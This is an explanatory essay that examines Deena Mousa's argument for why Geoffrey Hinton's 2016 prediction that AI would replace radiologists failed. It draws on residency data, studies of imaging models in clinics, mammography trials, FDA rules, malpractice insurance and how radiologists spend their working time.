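# Deena Mousa on why Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists failed

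## What did Hinton predict in 2016, and what happened to radiologists?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern artificial intelligence, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. He expected deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples, to outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists, pays them more, and has thousands of vacancies.

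Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in the magazine Works in Progress in September 2025, uses the remark as its example of an automation forecast that failed. Mousa was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She begins by noting that software had for years beaten radiologists on benchmarks, standard tests that compare models with doctors on a fixed set of cases. Yet hospitals were offering more places than ever in radiology residency, the hospital training that US doctors need after medical school to practise a specialty.

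### The remark and its setting

Hinton spoke on 27 October 2016 at the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference, at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. About 600 people attended, including technology executives, investors, government officials and journalists, according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016). The organiser, the Creative Destruction Lab, lists three other machine-learning researchers on Hinton's panel: Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov.

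Most quotations of Hinton's 2016 remark leave part of it out. The fullest wording combines the versions in Noah Smith's *Why do we still have so many radiologists?* (2025) and Robert Wachter's *Premature Autopsy*. Hinton compared a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and doesn't know it is about to fall, because it hasn't looked down. He said "People should stop training radiologists now" and called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." A forum thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, lightly paraphrases his reason, which was that deep learning "can get a lot more experience". A network can train on far more scans than a doctor sees in a career.

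The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls Hinton's "extraordinary confidence" and that no one else on stage objected. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* adds that Sutton nods in the video. Gans admits he found the argument compelling too. Deep learning was a prediction technique, and its success with images had started the AI boom.

In a June interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton described the occasion as "just a lecture at a hospital" and said he had not thought of it as a public statement. He had also mentioned a hospital much closer to the time, so this is not a recent mistake. In *AI versus MD* (2017), a New Yorker article by the physician and writer Siddhartha Mukherjee, Hinton repeated the Wile E. Coyote comparison and the timeline of five years, possibly ten, and added, "I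 said this at a hospital. It did not go down too well." He probably made the prediction at least twice. But the video that made the remark famous shows the Toronto conference, where he spoke to 600 people with the press in the room, and that speech was public by any ordinary standard.

The date matters because Hinton allowed that his forecast might take ten years. Ten years from the conference ended on 27 October 2026. Some writers count from late November instead. *Should I have become a radiologist?*, by the radiologist who blogs as ameyarad, dates the quotation to 24 November 2016. Both deadlines have passed. Hinton would have a few more months only if one counted from his 2017 restatement.

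### Three claims in one remark

Hinton conflated three claims, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others. One is that models will read images more accurately than radiologists do. He made this claim when he said "deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", and both of the dates he gave apply to it.

He also implied that models would take over the reading itself. Comparing radiologists to a coyote that hasn't noticed there is no ground underneath it suggests that they had already lost the work without realizing it. Hinton later conceded to Big Technology that the prediction was a bad one, and said it had been that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". Gans also treats this as the real forecast.

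Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists assumes that medicine will need fewer new ones. His remark that "we've got plenty of radiologists already" supports this, since it implies that the existing workforce could cover any remaining need until the software was ready. The advice also depends on how long training takes. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic counts four years of medical school, a preliminary year of general medicine, four years of radiology and then one or two of further specialisation. Someone who entered medical school in 2016 would have started work as a specialist in 2026 or 2027, just as Hinton's longer deadline ran out, and if he was right about the software, the job would no longer exist.

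A model can be more accurate than a radiologist and still go unused. Even a hospital that hands much of the reading to software can still want as many radiologists as before. Gans argues that Hinton had the expertise to judge what AI can do with a scan, but that whether to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside that expertise.

### How Mousa uses it

Mousa presents Hinton as a forecaster of employment. She quotes only his advice to stop training radiologists, leaving out the coyote comparison and the five- and ten-year timelines. She calls radiology "a field optimized for human replacement" because it has digital inputs, pattern-recognition tasks and clear benchmarks. She argues that if the most extreme predictions about AI's effect on jobs and wages were true, radiology "should be the canary in the coal mine".

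Mousa concedes much of Hinton's point about accuracy, at least on tests. Her opening example is CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, which she says detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. She says the job has survived because models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, regulators and insurers resist software that works without a doctor, and reading scans takes up only a minority of a radiologist's time.

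Leaving out the dates made the forecast look more settled than it was. In September 2025, the five-year deadline had long passed, but the ten-year deadline was still about thirteen months away. The omission does less harm to Mousa's main point, because Hinton's advice was to act "now", and it can be judged by what would have happened if people had followed it.

### Pay, numbers and training places

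Mousa reports a record 1,208 radiology residency places in 2025, 4 per cent more than in 2024, and vacancy rates at an all-time high. She puts radiologists' average income that year at $520,000, the second highest of any medical specialty and over 48 per cent above the 2015 average. She doesn't mention adjusting for inflation, so the gain in purchasing power was presumably smaller.

The figures have since gone up again. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites a survey by the medical website Medscape that put average pay at $571,000 for 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Mousa's figure is also dated 2025, but a one-year rise of that size suggests that hers comes from the previous survey. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active US radiologists had grown by about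 10 per cent over ten years. A recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

Press accounts often cite the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that its radiology staff grew by 55 per cent after 2016, to about 400. That is more than five times the national growth rate, so Mayo is not typical of the profession.

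Each March a national programme called the Match pairs applicants with residencies. The table shows training places in diagnostic radiology by year, adding together the first-year and second-year places that Residency Programs List's *Radiology-diagnostic Residency* gives separately. "US MD graduates" are graduates of American schools that award the MD. Other places go to graduates of American osteopathic schools, which award the DO, and of schools abroad.

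| Match year | Places offered | Taken by US MD graduates | Share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,053 | 780 | 74% |
| 2018 | 1,069 | 805 | 75% |
| 2019 | 1,079 | 776 | 72% |
| 2020 | 1,113 | 749 | 67% |
| 2021 | 1,108 | 785 | 71% |
| 2022 | 1,129 | 842 | 75% |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 904 | 79% |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 869 | 75% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 865 | 72% |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 872 | 70% |

The 2025 total confirms Mousa's figure of 1,208 places, but they cover diagnostic radiology alone, not all radiology specialties as she writes. Interventional radiologists, who use imaging to guide procedures inside the body, have their own residencies. With those included, programmes offered 1,478 places in 2026, 5 per cent more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site, reported that first-year interventional places rose from 52 to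 70 in a single year. Diagnostic places as a whole rose by less than 3 per cent. Hospitals are still adding trainees to read scans, but places are growing fastest in interventional work, which image-reading software does least to replace.

If residencies had followed Hinton's advice and closed to new entrants from the 2017 Match onwards, the first five years alone would have removed 5,422 of the places in the table. Nearly all of those places were filled, and the residents were due to finish by the summer of 2026. Without them, the country would be short of about five thousand radiologists on top of its existing vacancies.

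This evidence nearly settles the claim about radiologist numbers for the decade Hinton named, but it is a much weaker test of the models' accuracy. Pay and headcount could look the same whether the models were less accurate than radiologists or more accurate but little used. High pay and unfilled jobs can result from a small supply of radiologists as well as from strong demand, so the forecast itself may have helped cause the shortage by frightening students away.

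### Did the forecast put students off?

Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, believes Hinton's forecast did frighten medical students. He writes that radiology residencies had always been highly competitive, but in 2020 graduates of US medical schools filled only 41 per cent of the places because they had decided the career was too risky. By 2024, he says, the number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled.

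The Match data do not support either number. US MD graduates took 67 per cent of the places in 2020, and adding osteopathic graduates, who also come from American schools, brings the share to 83 per cent. Wachter's 41 per cent seems to describe only the places that begin in the first year after medical school. Most radiology residents spend that year in general medicine, so most radiology places begin in the second year. In 2020, 123 of the 1,113 places began in the first year, and US MD graduates took 52 of those, or 42 per cent. The number of US MD graduates entering the specialty then rose 16 per cent, from 749 in 2020 to 869 in 2024. Even among first-year places the rise was 60 per cent, well short of a doubling.

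There was a dip, and its timing fits Wachter's account. Most students who matched in 2020 had entered medical school in 2016, and many articles predicted the end of radiology while they were choosing a specialty. The resident in The New Republic knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions. But the drop between 2018 and 2020 was 56 people, and others filled the places. *A 15-Year Analysis of International Medical Graduates Matching Into Diagnostic Radiology Residency* (2020) found that 97.3 per cent of places were filled in 2020. The number of radiologists in training barely fell, so the forecast can explain very little of today's shortage.

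The same study shows that American graduates' share of filled radiology places fell from 89.7 per cent in 2006 to 69.2 per cent in 2020. The worst year for filling places overall was 2015, the year before Hinton's forecast, when programmes filled only 86.7 per cent of them. His forecast could not have driven students away before 2016, and some of the decline between then and 2020 may be a continuation of the older trend.

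Interest has weakened again since 2023, the best year in the table. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) reported a shrinking pool of applicants, and the pool shrank again in 2026, when the share of places going to US MD graduates fell to 70 per cent. These counts don't show how much of the decline is due to fear of AI and how much to other motives, such as the length of the training or the appeal of other specialties. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez she worries that talk of replacement, even if unfounded, could discourage students and make the shortage worse.

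## Why did models that beat radiologists in tests do worse in hospitals?

Mousa's first explanation is that models lose much of their advantage outside the tests in which they beat radiologists. Even the win by CheXNet, the pneumonia model she cites, was narrower than it sounds. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) tested the model on 420 chest X-rays it had not been trained on. Four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled the same images.

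The researchers compared CheXNet with four radiologists by F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of a reader's pneumonia diagnoses that are right, with recall (R), the share of pneumonia cases the reader finds. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), so low precision or low recall produces a low score. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The difference was barely statistically significant, and one radiologist scored 0.442, higher than CheXNet.

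The researchers had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia. They scored CheXNet by its agreement with each radiologist, and each radiologist by agreement with the other three and with CheXNet. A high score therefore showed agreement with the other readers, not necessarily a correct diagnosis. The low scores for both CheXNet and the radiologists suggest that the radiologists often disagreed. Like the model, the radiologists had neither the patient's history nor a side view of the chest. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that up to 15 per cent of accurate diagnoses need the side view.

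The paper supports a weaker claim than Mousa's. The model agreed with four radiologists slightly more than they agreed with the rest of the group, in a test that covered one disease and used images from the same collection as the model's training data.

### Narrow models and tidy test sets

Pneumonia is also a tiny part of what a radiologist looks for. According to Mousa, most radiology models answer one question about one type of scan, such as whether a chest CT shows lung nodules or a rib fracture. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Some platforms run many models together, but they produce a list of separate answers, not a description of the scan.

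The models also cluster where developers can find plenty of labelled examples. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of models but only a minority of scans in American hospitals. Spine, thyroid and vascular imaging have few products. The number of products keeps growing, but more models for the same conditions don't help patients who need other scans. Mousa's essay counts about 700 radiology models, while Knowable Magazine counts 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices with US clearance in early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

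Tests also use the cases doctors already find easiest. Researchers need to know the right answer, so they keep scans on which two or three experts agree, or for which a tissue sample confirms the diagnosis, and they discard images that are blurred, dark or taken at an odd angle. Mousa cites a 2022 study in which a pneumonia algorithm did worse when the disease was mild, or when fluid or a collapsed lung looked like pneumonia. One radiologist told her about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they make in the image.

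Human test scores have a similar weakness. Mousa mentions a study of 27 doctors who read mammograms, which found essentially no relation between their accuracy on a standard test set and their accuracy with live patients. If that holds more widely, beating radiologists on a test set is weak evidence of who would do better in a clinic.

### One model in three hospital systems

Mousa writes that a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Her example is a pneumonia model, and her description best fits the one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a 2018 paper by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues. They rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

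They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC on images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
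| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The model did significantly worse elsewhere in three of the five comparisons. In the other two, both at Indiana, the drop could be due to chance, partly because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases. The largest drop, from 0.931 to 0.815, was under 12 points.

That largest fall came about because a model could do well on the combined test by working out where an image came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9 per cent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One of its clues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

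The combined model scored 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each hospital's images separately. Its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse, so the 0.931 was the misleading score. To check, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model scored 0.739 on images from its own hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the score on its own hospitals' images rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

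This is more worrying than a model that only needs adjusting to new equipment, because a hospital that saw only the model's score at its home hospital would believe it was buying a skill the model never had. The risk is also common. Mousa says that among models in 2024 with a reported number of test sites, 38 per cent used data from a single hospital.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

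A model can also fail to help the doctor who uses it even when it works as advertised. Mousa's evidence comes from computer-aided detection (she calls it computer-aided diagnosis), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a doctor to check. US regulators approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for it in 2001. By 2010 American radiologists were using it on about 74 per cent of mammograms.

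Early tests had been promising. In the 2003 paper *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists reviewed 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women who had been given the all-clear and were later found to have cancer. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1 per cent of readings with the software and 32.2 per cent without it. They also flagged more of the healthy women, 23.9 per cent with the software and 16.9 per cent without it.

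In ordinary clinics, computer-aided detection software led to more false alarms without finding more cancers. Fenton and colleagues, writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2007, analysed about 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*, biopsies rose by 19.7 per cent while the rate of cancer detection stayed the same. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who get an all-clear, fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, so false alarms rose by almost a third.

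Seven clinics is a small sample, and a larger analysis found much less harm. It covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used the software. Specificity fell only from 91.9 to 91.4 per cent, according to NEJM Clinician, and sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers catch, didn't change. The 20 per cent rise in biopsies that Mousa quotes is therefore probably a high estimate of the harm, but her main point that the software found no more cancers still holds.

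She also compares the software with double reading, in which a second doctor reads every mammogram. In the review she cites, which covers 27 studies, the software didn't raise the cancer detection rate but led clinics to call back 10 per cent more women. A second reader caught more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks. Mousa's conclusion that the software was "much worse than another pair of eyes" is too strong. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial with 31,057 women, compared the two directly and found that one reader with the software caught almost exactly as many cancers as two readers did, but called back somewhat more women.

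### How prompts can make a reader worse

Mousa attributes the disappointing results to doctors relying too much on the software's prompts. She cites a 2004 experiment in which 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with prompts and found barely half of the cancers. A second group read the same films without the software and found 68 per cent.

Those numbers come from an experiment that followed a British clinical trial, though Mousa implies that they come from the trial itself. The experiment was reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004). The same group's *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (2005) explains that the experiment concentrated on cases where the software had failed to detect the cancer. The result therefore shows what happens when prompts are wrong,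 but doesn't measure how often they are wrong. Because this was a controlled reading experiment, it also doesn't support Mousa's claim that doctors defer to software in clinics in a way they don't in the laboratory.

The effect itself looks real. *The message matters*, a study of how the wording of prompts affects readers, describes a pattern across several earlier experiments. Readers miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly, but when it fails to mark a cancer, they miss more than they would without the software. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that a prompt draws the eye to one area, so the reader searches the rest of the image less thoroughly. It also suggests that a prompt can make readers more inclined to call an unmarked lump harmless, even when they notice it.

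Whether a radiologist does better with the software than alone depends on how often the software is right. In an invented example, a radiologist working alone finds 80 of every 100 cancers. With the software, the radiologist finds 85 per cent of the cancers it marks, but only 60 per cent of those it leaves unmarked. If the software marks 70 of the 100, the radiologist finds 77 or 78, fewer than when working alone. If it marks 90, the radiologist finds 82 or 83. The radiologist is equally suggestible in both cases, so the improvement comes from the software marking more of the cancers.

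The software in Mousa's studies is more than twenty years old, which matters for her argument, but better models don't remove the problem. Knowable Magazine mentions a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing wrong AI predictions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes work by Pesapane and colleagues, who warn that modern AI could repeat the failure of computer-aided detection. They suggest that radiologists read the scan and write down their impression before they see the software's answer.

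### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on modern software in a working clinic comes from a Swedish trial and goes against Mousa. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, helped by the software's marks.

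Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and gave no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that radiologists had to do 44 per cent fewer readings with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which screening is supposed to prevent, were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

Mousa doesn't mention the trial, though its interim results had been out for two years when she published. The omission is serious because her detailed evidence for a gap between tests and clinics, which she says has persisted "since the earliest days" of computer aids, comes from mammography. In the trial, AI helped with that same task, and the trial used newer software and had a far better study design than the 43-clinic comparison.

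The trial doesn't show that software can read mammograms alone, because a radiologist looked at every image. The software would also save fewer readings in American clinics, where one radiologist usually reads a screening mammogram. Breast cancer is one of the three areas that already have the most products, so success there doesn't weaken Mousa's point about narrow coverage.

### General-purpose models

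Publicly available chatbots are a separate line of progress, and they are improving very fast. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) gave people and models 50 difficult cases and asked for a single diagnosis from the image. In September 2025, the month of Mousa's essay, four radiologists averaged 83 per cent, four trainees 45 per cent, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30 per cent. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), from the same group at CRASH Lab, reported 51 per cent for Google's new model.

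A second version, from mid-2026, has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. The best model came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The main score also counts confidence. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists got 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 758.

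The second score matters more for hospital work, because a doctor has to recheck every answer from a model that is as confident when wrong as when right. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, so the gap may already be smaller. RadLE is also a tidy test in Mousa's sense, because its first version included only cases with one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image.

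Results on ordinary X-rays are worse. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares a specialised model that drafts radiology reports with general-purpose models on practice papers for a British radiology exam. None of the general-purpose models passed any of the 70 papers that mixed normal and abnormal X-rays. They also failed all 16 papers that contained only abnormal cases, so a tendency to see disease in healthy patients doesn't seem to be the only cause. The comparison comes from the specialised model's developer, which had an incentive to choose a test that suited its model.

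### Does one model per question still hold?

Mousa's claim that "for every individual question, a new model is required" was an overstatement even in 2025. Rajpurkar and colleagues had already extended CheXNet from pneumonia to 14 chest conditions in their original paper.

It is now out of date. On 18 September 2026, *Science* published RADAR, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a Zhejiang University hospital. The model looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs and structures on a single CT scan. According to the abstract, *RADAR*, its developers trained it on more than 400,000 scans and the reports doctors had written about them, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The model first separates the organs, then links each one to the matching sentences in the report. Its designers got the idea from watching radiologists, who check an abdomen organ by organ.

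In a test on 300 patients, RADAR did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists, according to *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻. The three who beat it were all senior. When the radiologists used it as an aid, they caught about 10 per cent more disease and read each scan 30.7 per cent faster. The radiologists had only the images, whereas in a hospital they would also know the patient's symptoms and test results.

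RADAR's performance also dropped less at outside hospitals than the rebuilt CheXNet's did. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.913 on internal data and about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals. The outside hospitals covered between 68 and 136 of the conditions, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is far smaller than 20 points.

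Other models write the draft report, which addresses Mousa's complaint that software gives a list of findings instead of a description. *Astra* (2026) presents a CT model that sped up the drafting of chest reports by 29.6 per cent and made abdominal reports 11.3 per cent more complete.

Specialised models still have some advantage. On one set of abdominal scans, *Super-Generalist* (2026) found that adding specialist knowledge to a general model raised its average AUC from 84.9 per cent to between 85.8 and 86.7. RADAR works only on abdominal CT scans taken with contrast dye, which makes it unsuitable for screening healthy people, as 夏 (2026) points out in *AI医生的“全科时代”来了*. "One model per question" may still describe most of what hospitals can buy, but it is no longer a limit on the technology.

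No trial like the Swedish one has yet randomly assigned patients to readings with or without RADAR. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Zhejiang hospital, told 新智元 that colleagues keep asking when they can have it. Xiao wants doctors to read each scan before consulting the model, because young doctors who write senior-level reports with its help return to their old level when it is switched off. Pesapane and colleagues recommend a similar order.

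## Why might better models still not mean fewer radiologists?

Mousa's other two reasons would apply even if a model read every scan correctly. First, American regulators and insurers make it hard to use software without a doctor. Second, radiologists do much besides reading scans, and faster reading leads doctors to order more scans.

### Assistive and autonomous tools

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, divides imaging software into two groups. An assistive tool marks suspicious areas or moves urgent scans up the queue, and a licensed doctor still reads the scan and signs the report. According to Mousa, the maker of an assistive tool only has to show that it performs as well as a product already on the market. An autonomous tool gives a result without a doctor reading the image, and its maker must prove that it will reject any image it can't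 handle, including blurred images and those from unusual scanners. The standard is higher because, with no doctor checking, a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

Mousa's example of an autonomous tool is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. It works only if the patient is an adult who has never been diagnosed with retinopathy and the clinic supplies two photographs of the retina, each at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the picture, the software has to stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

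IDx-DR isn't a radiology product, as one reader objected in the comments at Works in Progress. Mousa lists it among radiology models and says "a few" can work without a doctor, but it is the only one of those she names. As of December 2026, no autonomous radiology tool seems to have US clearance.

Even software built on newer, broader models reaches American hospitals as an assistive tool. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a product, cleared in September, that uses a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) only to point out suspected abnormalities. Software that drafts whole reports is further behind. As of June, the FDA had authorised none of these tools, though some practices were using them in research studies, according to a news round-up from the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026). Two have since received "breakthrough"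 status, which can speed up a company's dealings with the FDA but doesn't allow it to sell the product. One is Aidoc's First Read, whose drafts clinicians must approve (Iversen, 2026, *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough designation for AI radiology report drafting tool*). The other is from Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

Europe has gone further than the US. In September 2026, the breast-screening company Vara won certification for software that can report normal mammograms in 32 European countries without a radiologist looking at them, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. The American barrier is therefore partly a choice about how much risk to accept.

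Radiologists have helped keep the regulatory barrier in place. In 2020 their two main American societies asked the FDA to delay creating an approval route for autonomous AI, as Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. The societies had an obvious interest in the outcome, but their main argument was sound. They said that nobody had good criteria for telling whether a model would work at other hospitals, a problem the rebuilt CheXNet had shown two years earlier.

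The FDA has since considered loosening the rules for assistive software. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) responds to a proposal to exempt detection and triage tools from the notice that makers must file before selling them. The exemption would bring more of these tools to market sooner, but a doctor would still have to read every scan.

### Does a retrained model need new approval?

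Mousa also says a company that retrains an approved model must get approval again, which keeps products behind the latest research. This was out of date when she wrote it. Since the law changed in December 2022, companies have been able to ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how. The company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A plan can even cover software that keeps learning automatically. The FDA published the current version in August 2025, a month before Mousa's essay.

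Her statement is still true of significant changes that no plan covers. But companies do use the plans. The Indian company Qure.ai, for example, has one for a chest X-ray tool that the FDA cleared in 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*.

### Malpractice cover

A hospital that used an autonomous tool would also need someone to pay for the tool's mistakes. Mousa writes that diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts and that insurers worry one broken algorithm could harm many patients at once. She quotes contract wording under which "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". One insurer, Berkley, has a clause labelled "Absolute AI Exclusion". She says such wording is now common but doesn't say how many policies contain it.

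Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, carries product liability insurance and promises to compensate clinics for harm caused by the software's errors, as long as they followed the FDA's conditions. A radiology company could make the same promise, but it would take on much more risk if its software read whole CT scans instead of looking for one eye disease. Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that radiology vendors currently explicitly disclaim responsibility for diagnoses.

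### A hospital chief's proposal

Some hospital executives think the rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US. He told a panel on 25 March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace...* describes his plan for AI to read mammograms and X-rays first and for radiologists to check only those it flags as abnormal. Katz asked the other hospital chiefs on the panel why they shouldn't push New York to change its state regulations, which implies that federal clearance alone would not be enough.

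Two of them supported him. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said it would be "a game-changer". David Lubarsky of Westchester Medical Center said that when his system's software gives a negative result for a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. He gave no figure for how many healthy women it flags. The savings depend on that number, because a radiologist would have to read every flagged scan.

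Radiologists were furious. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". The evidence on mammograms doesn't support such a sweeping claim. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) cites studies in which software identified up to half of screening mammograms as almost certainly normal. When people read only the rest, the combined system was at least as accurate as people alone. Langlotz, a radiology professor at Stanford, adds that more evidence is needed.

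Suhail's argument is stronger for more complicated scans. Ricky Hu (2026), a radiology resident who has also worked as an AI engineer, describes a patient with abdominal pain whose CT scan showed a little gas and fluid and a faint haze beside one loop of bowel. The haze could have been harmless. Doctors diagnosed a perforated ulcer, which needs immediate surgery, only after combining the scan with earlier images, blood tests, a physical examination and a conversation with the emergency team. Hu wrote in May that no AI tool could do this. RADAR came out four months later, but it works from the images alone.

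Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, argues in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* that replacing radiologists wouldn't rescue the system's finances. He says that pay for radiology staff is less than 1 per cent of its $9.2 billion budget, so replacing every radiologist would save less than $92 million a year. The system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. A hospital executive could still want the savings, even if they didn't close the deficit.

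Everyone in this argument has something at stake. Katz and other executives want to cut costs, and radiologists are defending their jobs. Some of the radiologists also work for AI companies. Seth, who argues that AI should assist doctors and not replace them, is an executive at Rad AI. So is Andrew Del Gaizo, one of three radiologists who reply to Katz in Hall (2026), *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists*. Rad AI makes software for radiologists, so it has good reason to say that hospitals will keep needing them.

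### How much of the job is reading scans?

Mousa's third reason is that if AI took over more of the image reading, radiologists might simply spend more time on their other tasks. The evidence comes from Vancouver, where an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals for about 154 hours in the autumn of 2012 and recorded what they did. *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013) reports that reading images took 36.4 per cent of their time. The rest went on work such as supervising scans, carrying out procedures, teaching and consulting other doctors. Other staff interrupted them about six times an hour.

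One reader at Works in Progress objected that the total includes meals and personal time, which are irrelevant to what AI could replace. It also includes teaching and image-guided procedures, which many radiologists don't do. The published figures allow us to correct for some of this. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) reports that personal time took up 7.1 per cent of the day. Without it, reading rises to 39 per cent of the work. Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day* reports that procedures took another 10.9 per cent. Without those too, reading rises to 44 per cent. Excluding teaching as well would bring reading above half if teaching took more than about 9 per cent of the day, which is quite possible at hospitals that train residents.

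The sample matters more than the arithmetic, because all 14 radiologists worked day shifts in hospitals. A reader of Mousa's essay at Understanding AI pointed out that many radiologists now work from home and have almost no contact with patients, so reading scans must be most of their job.

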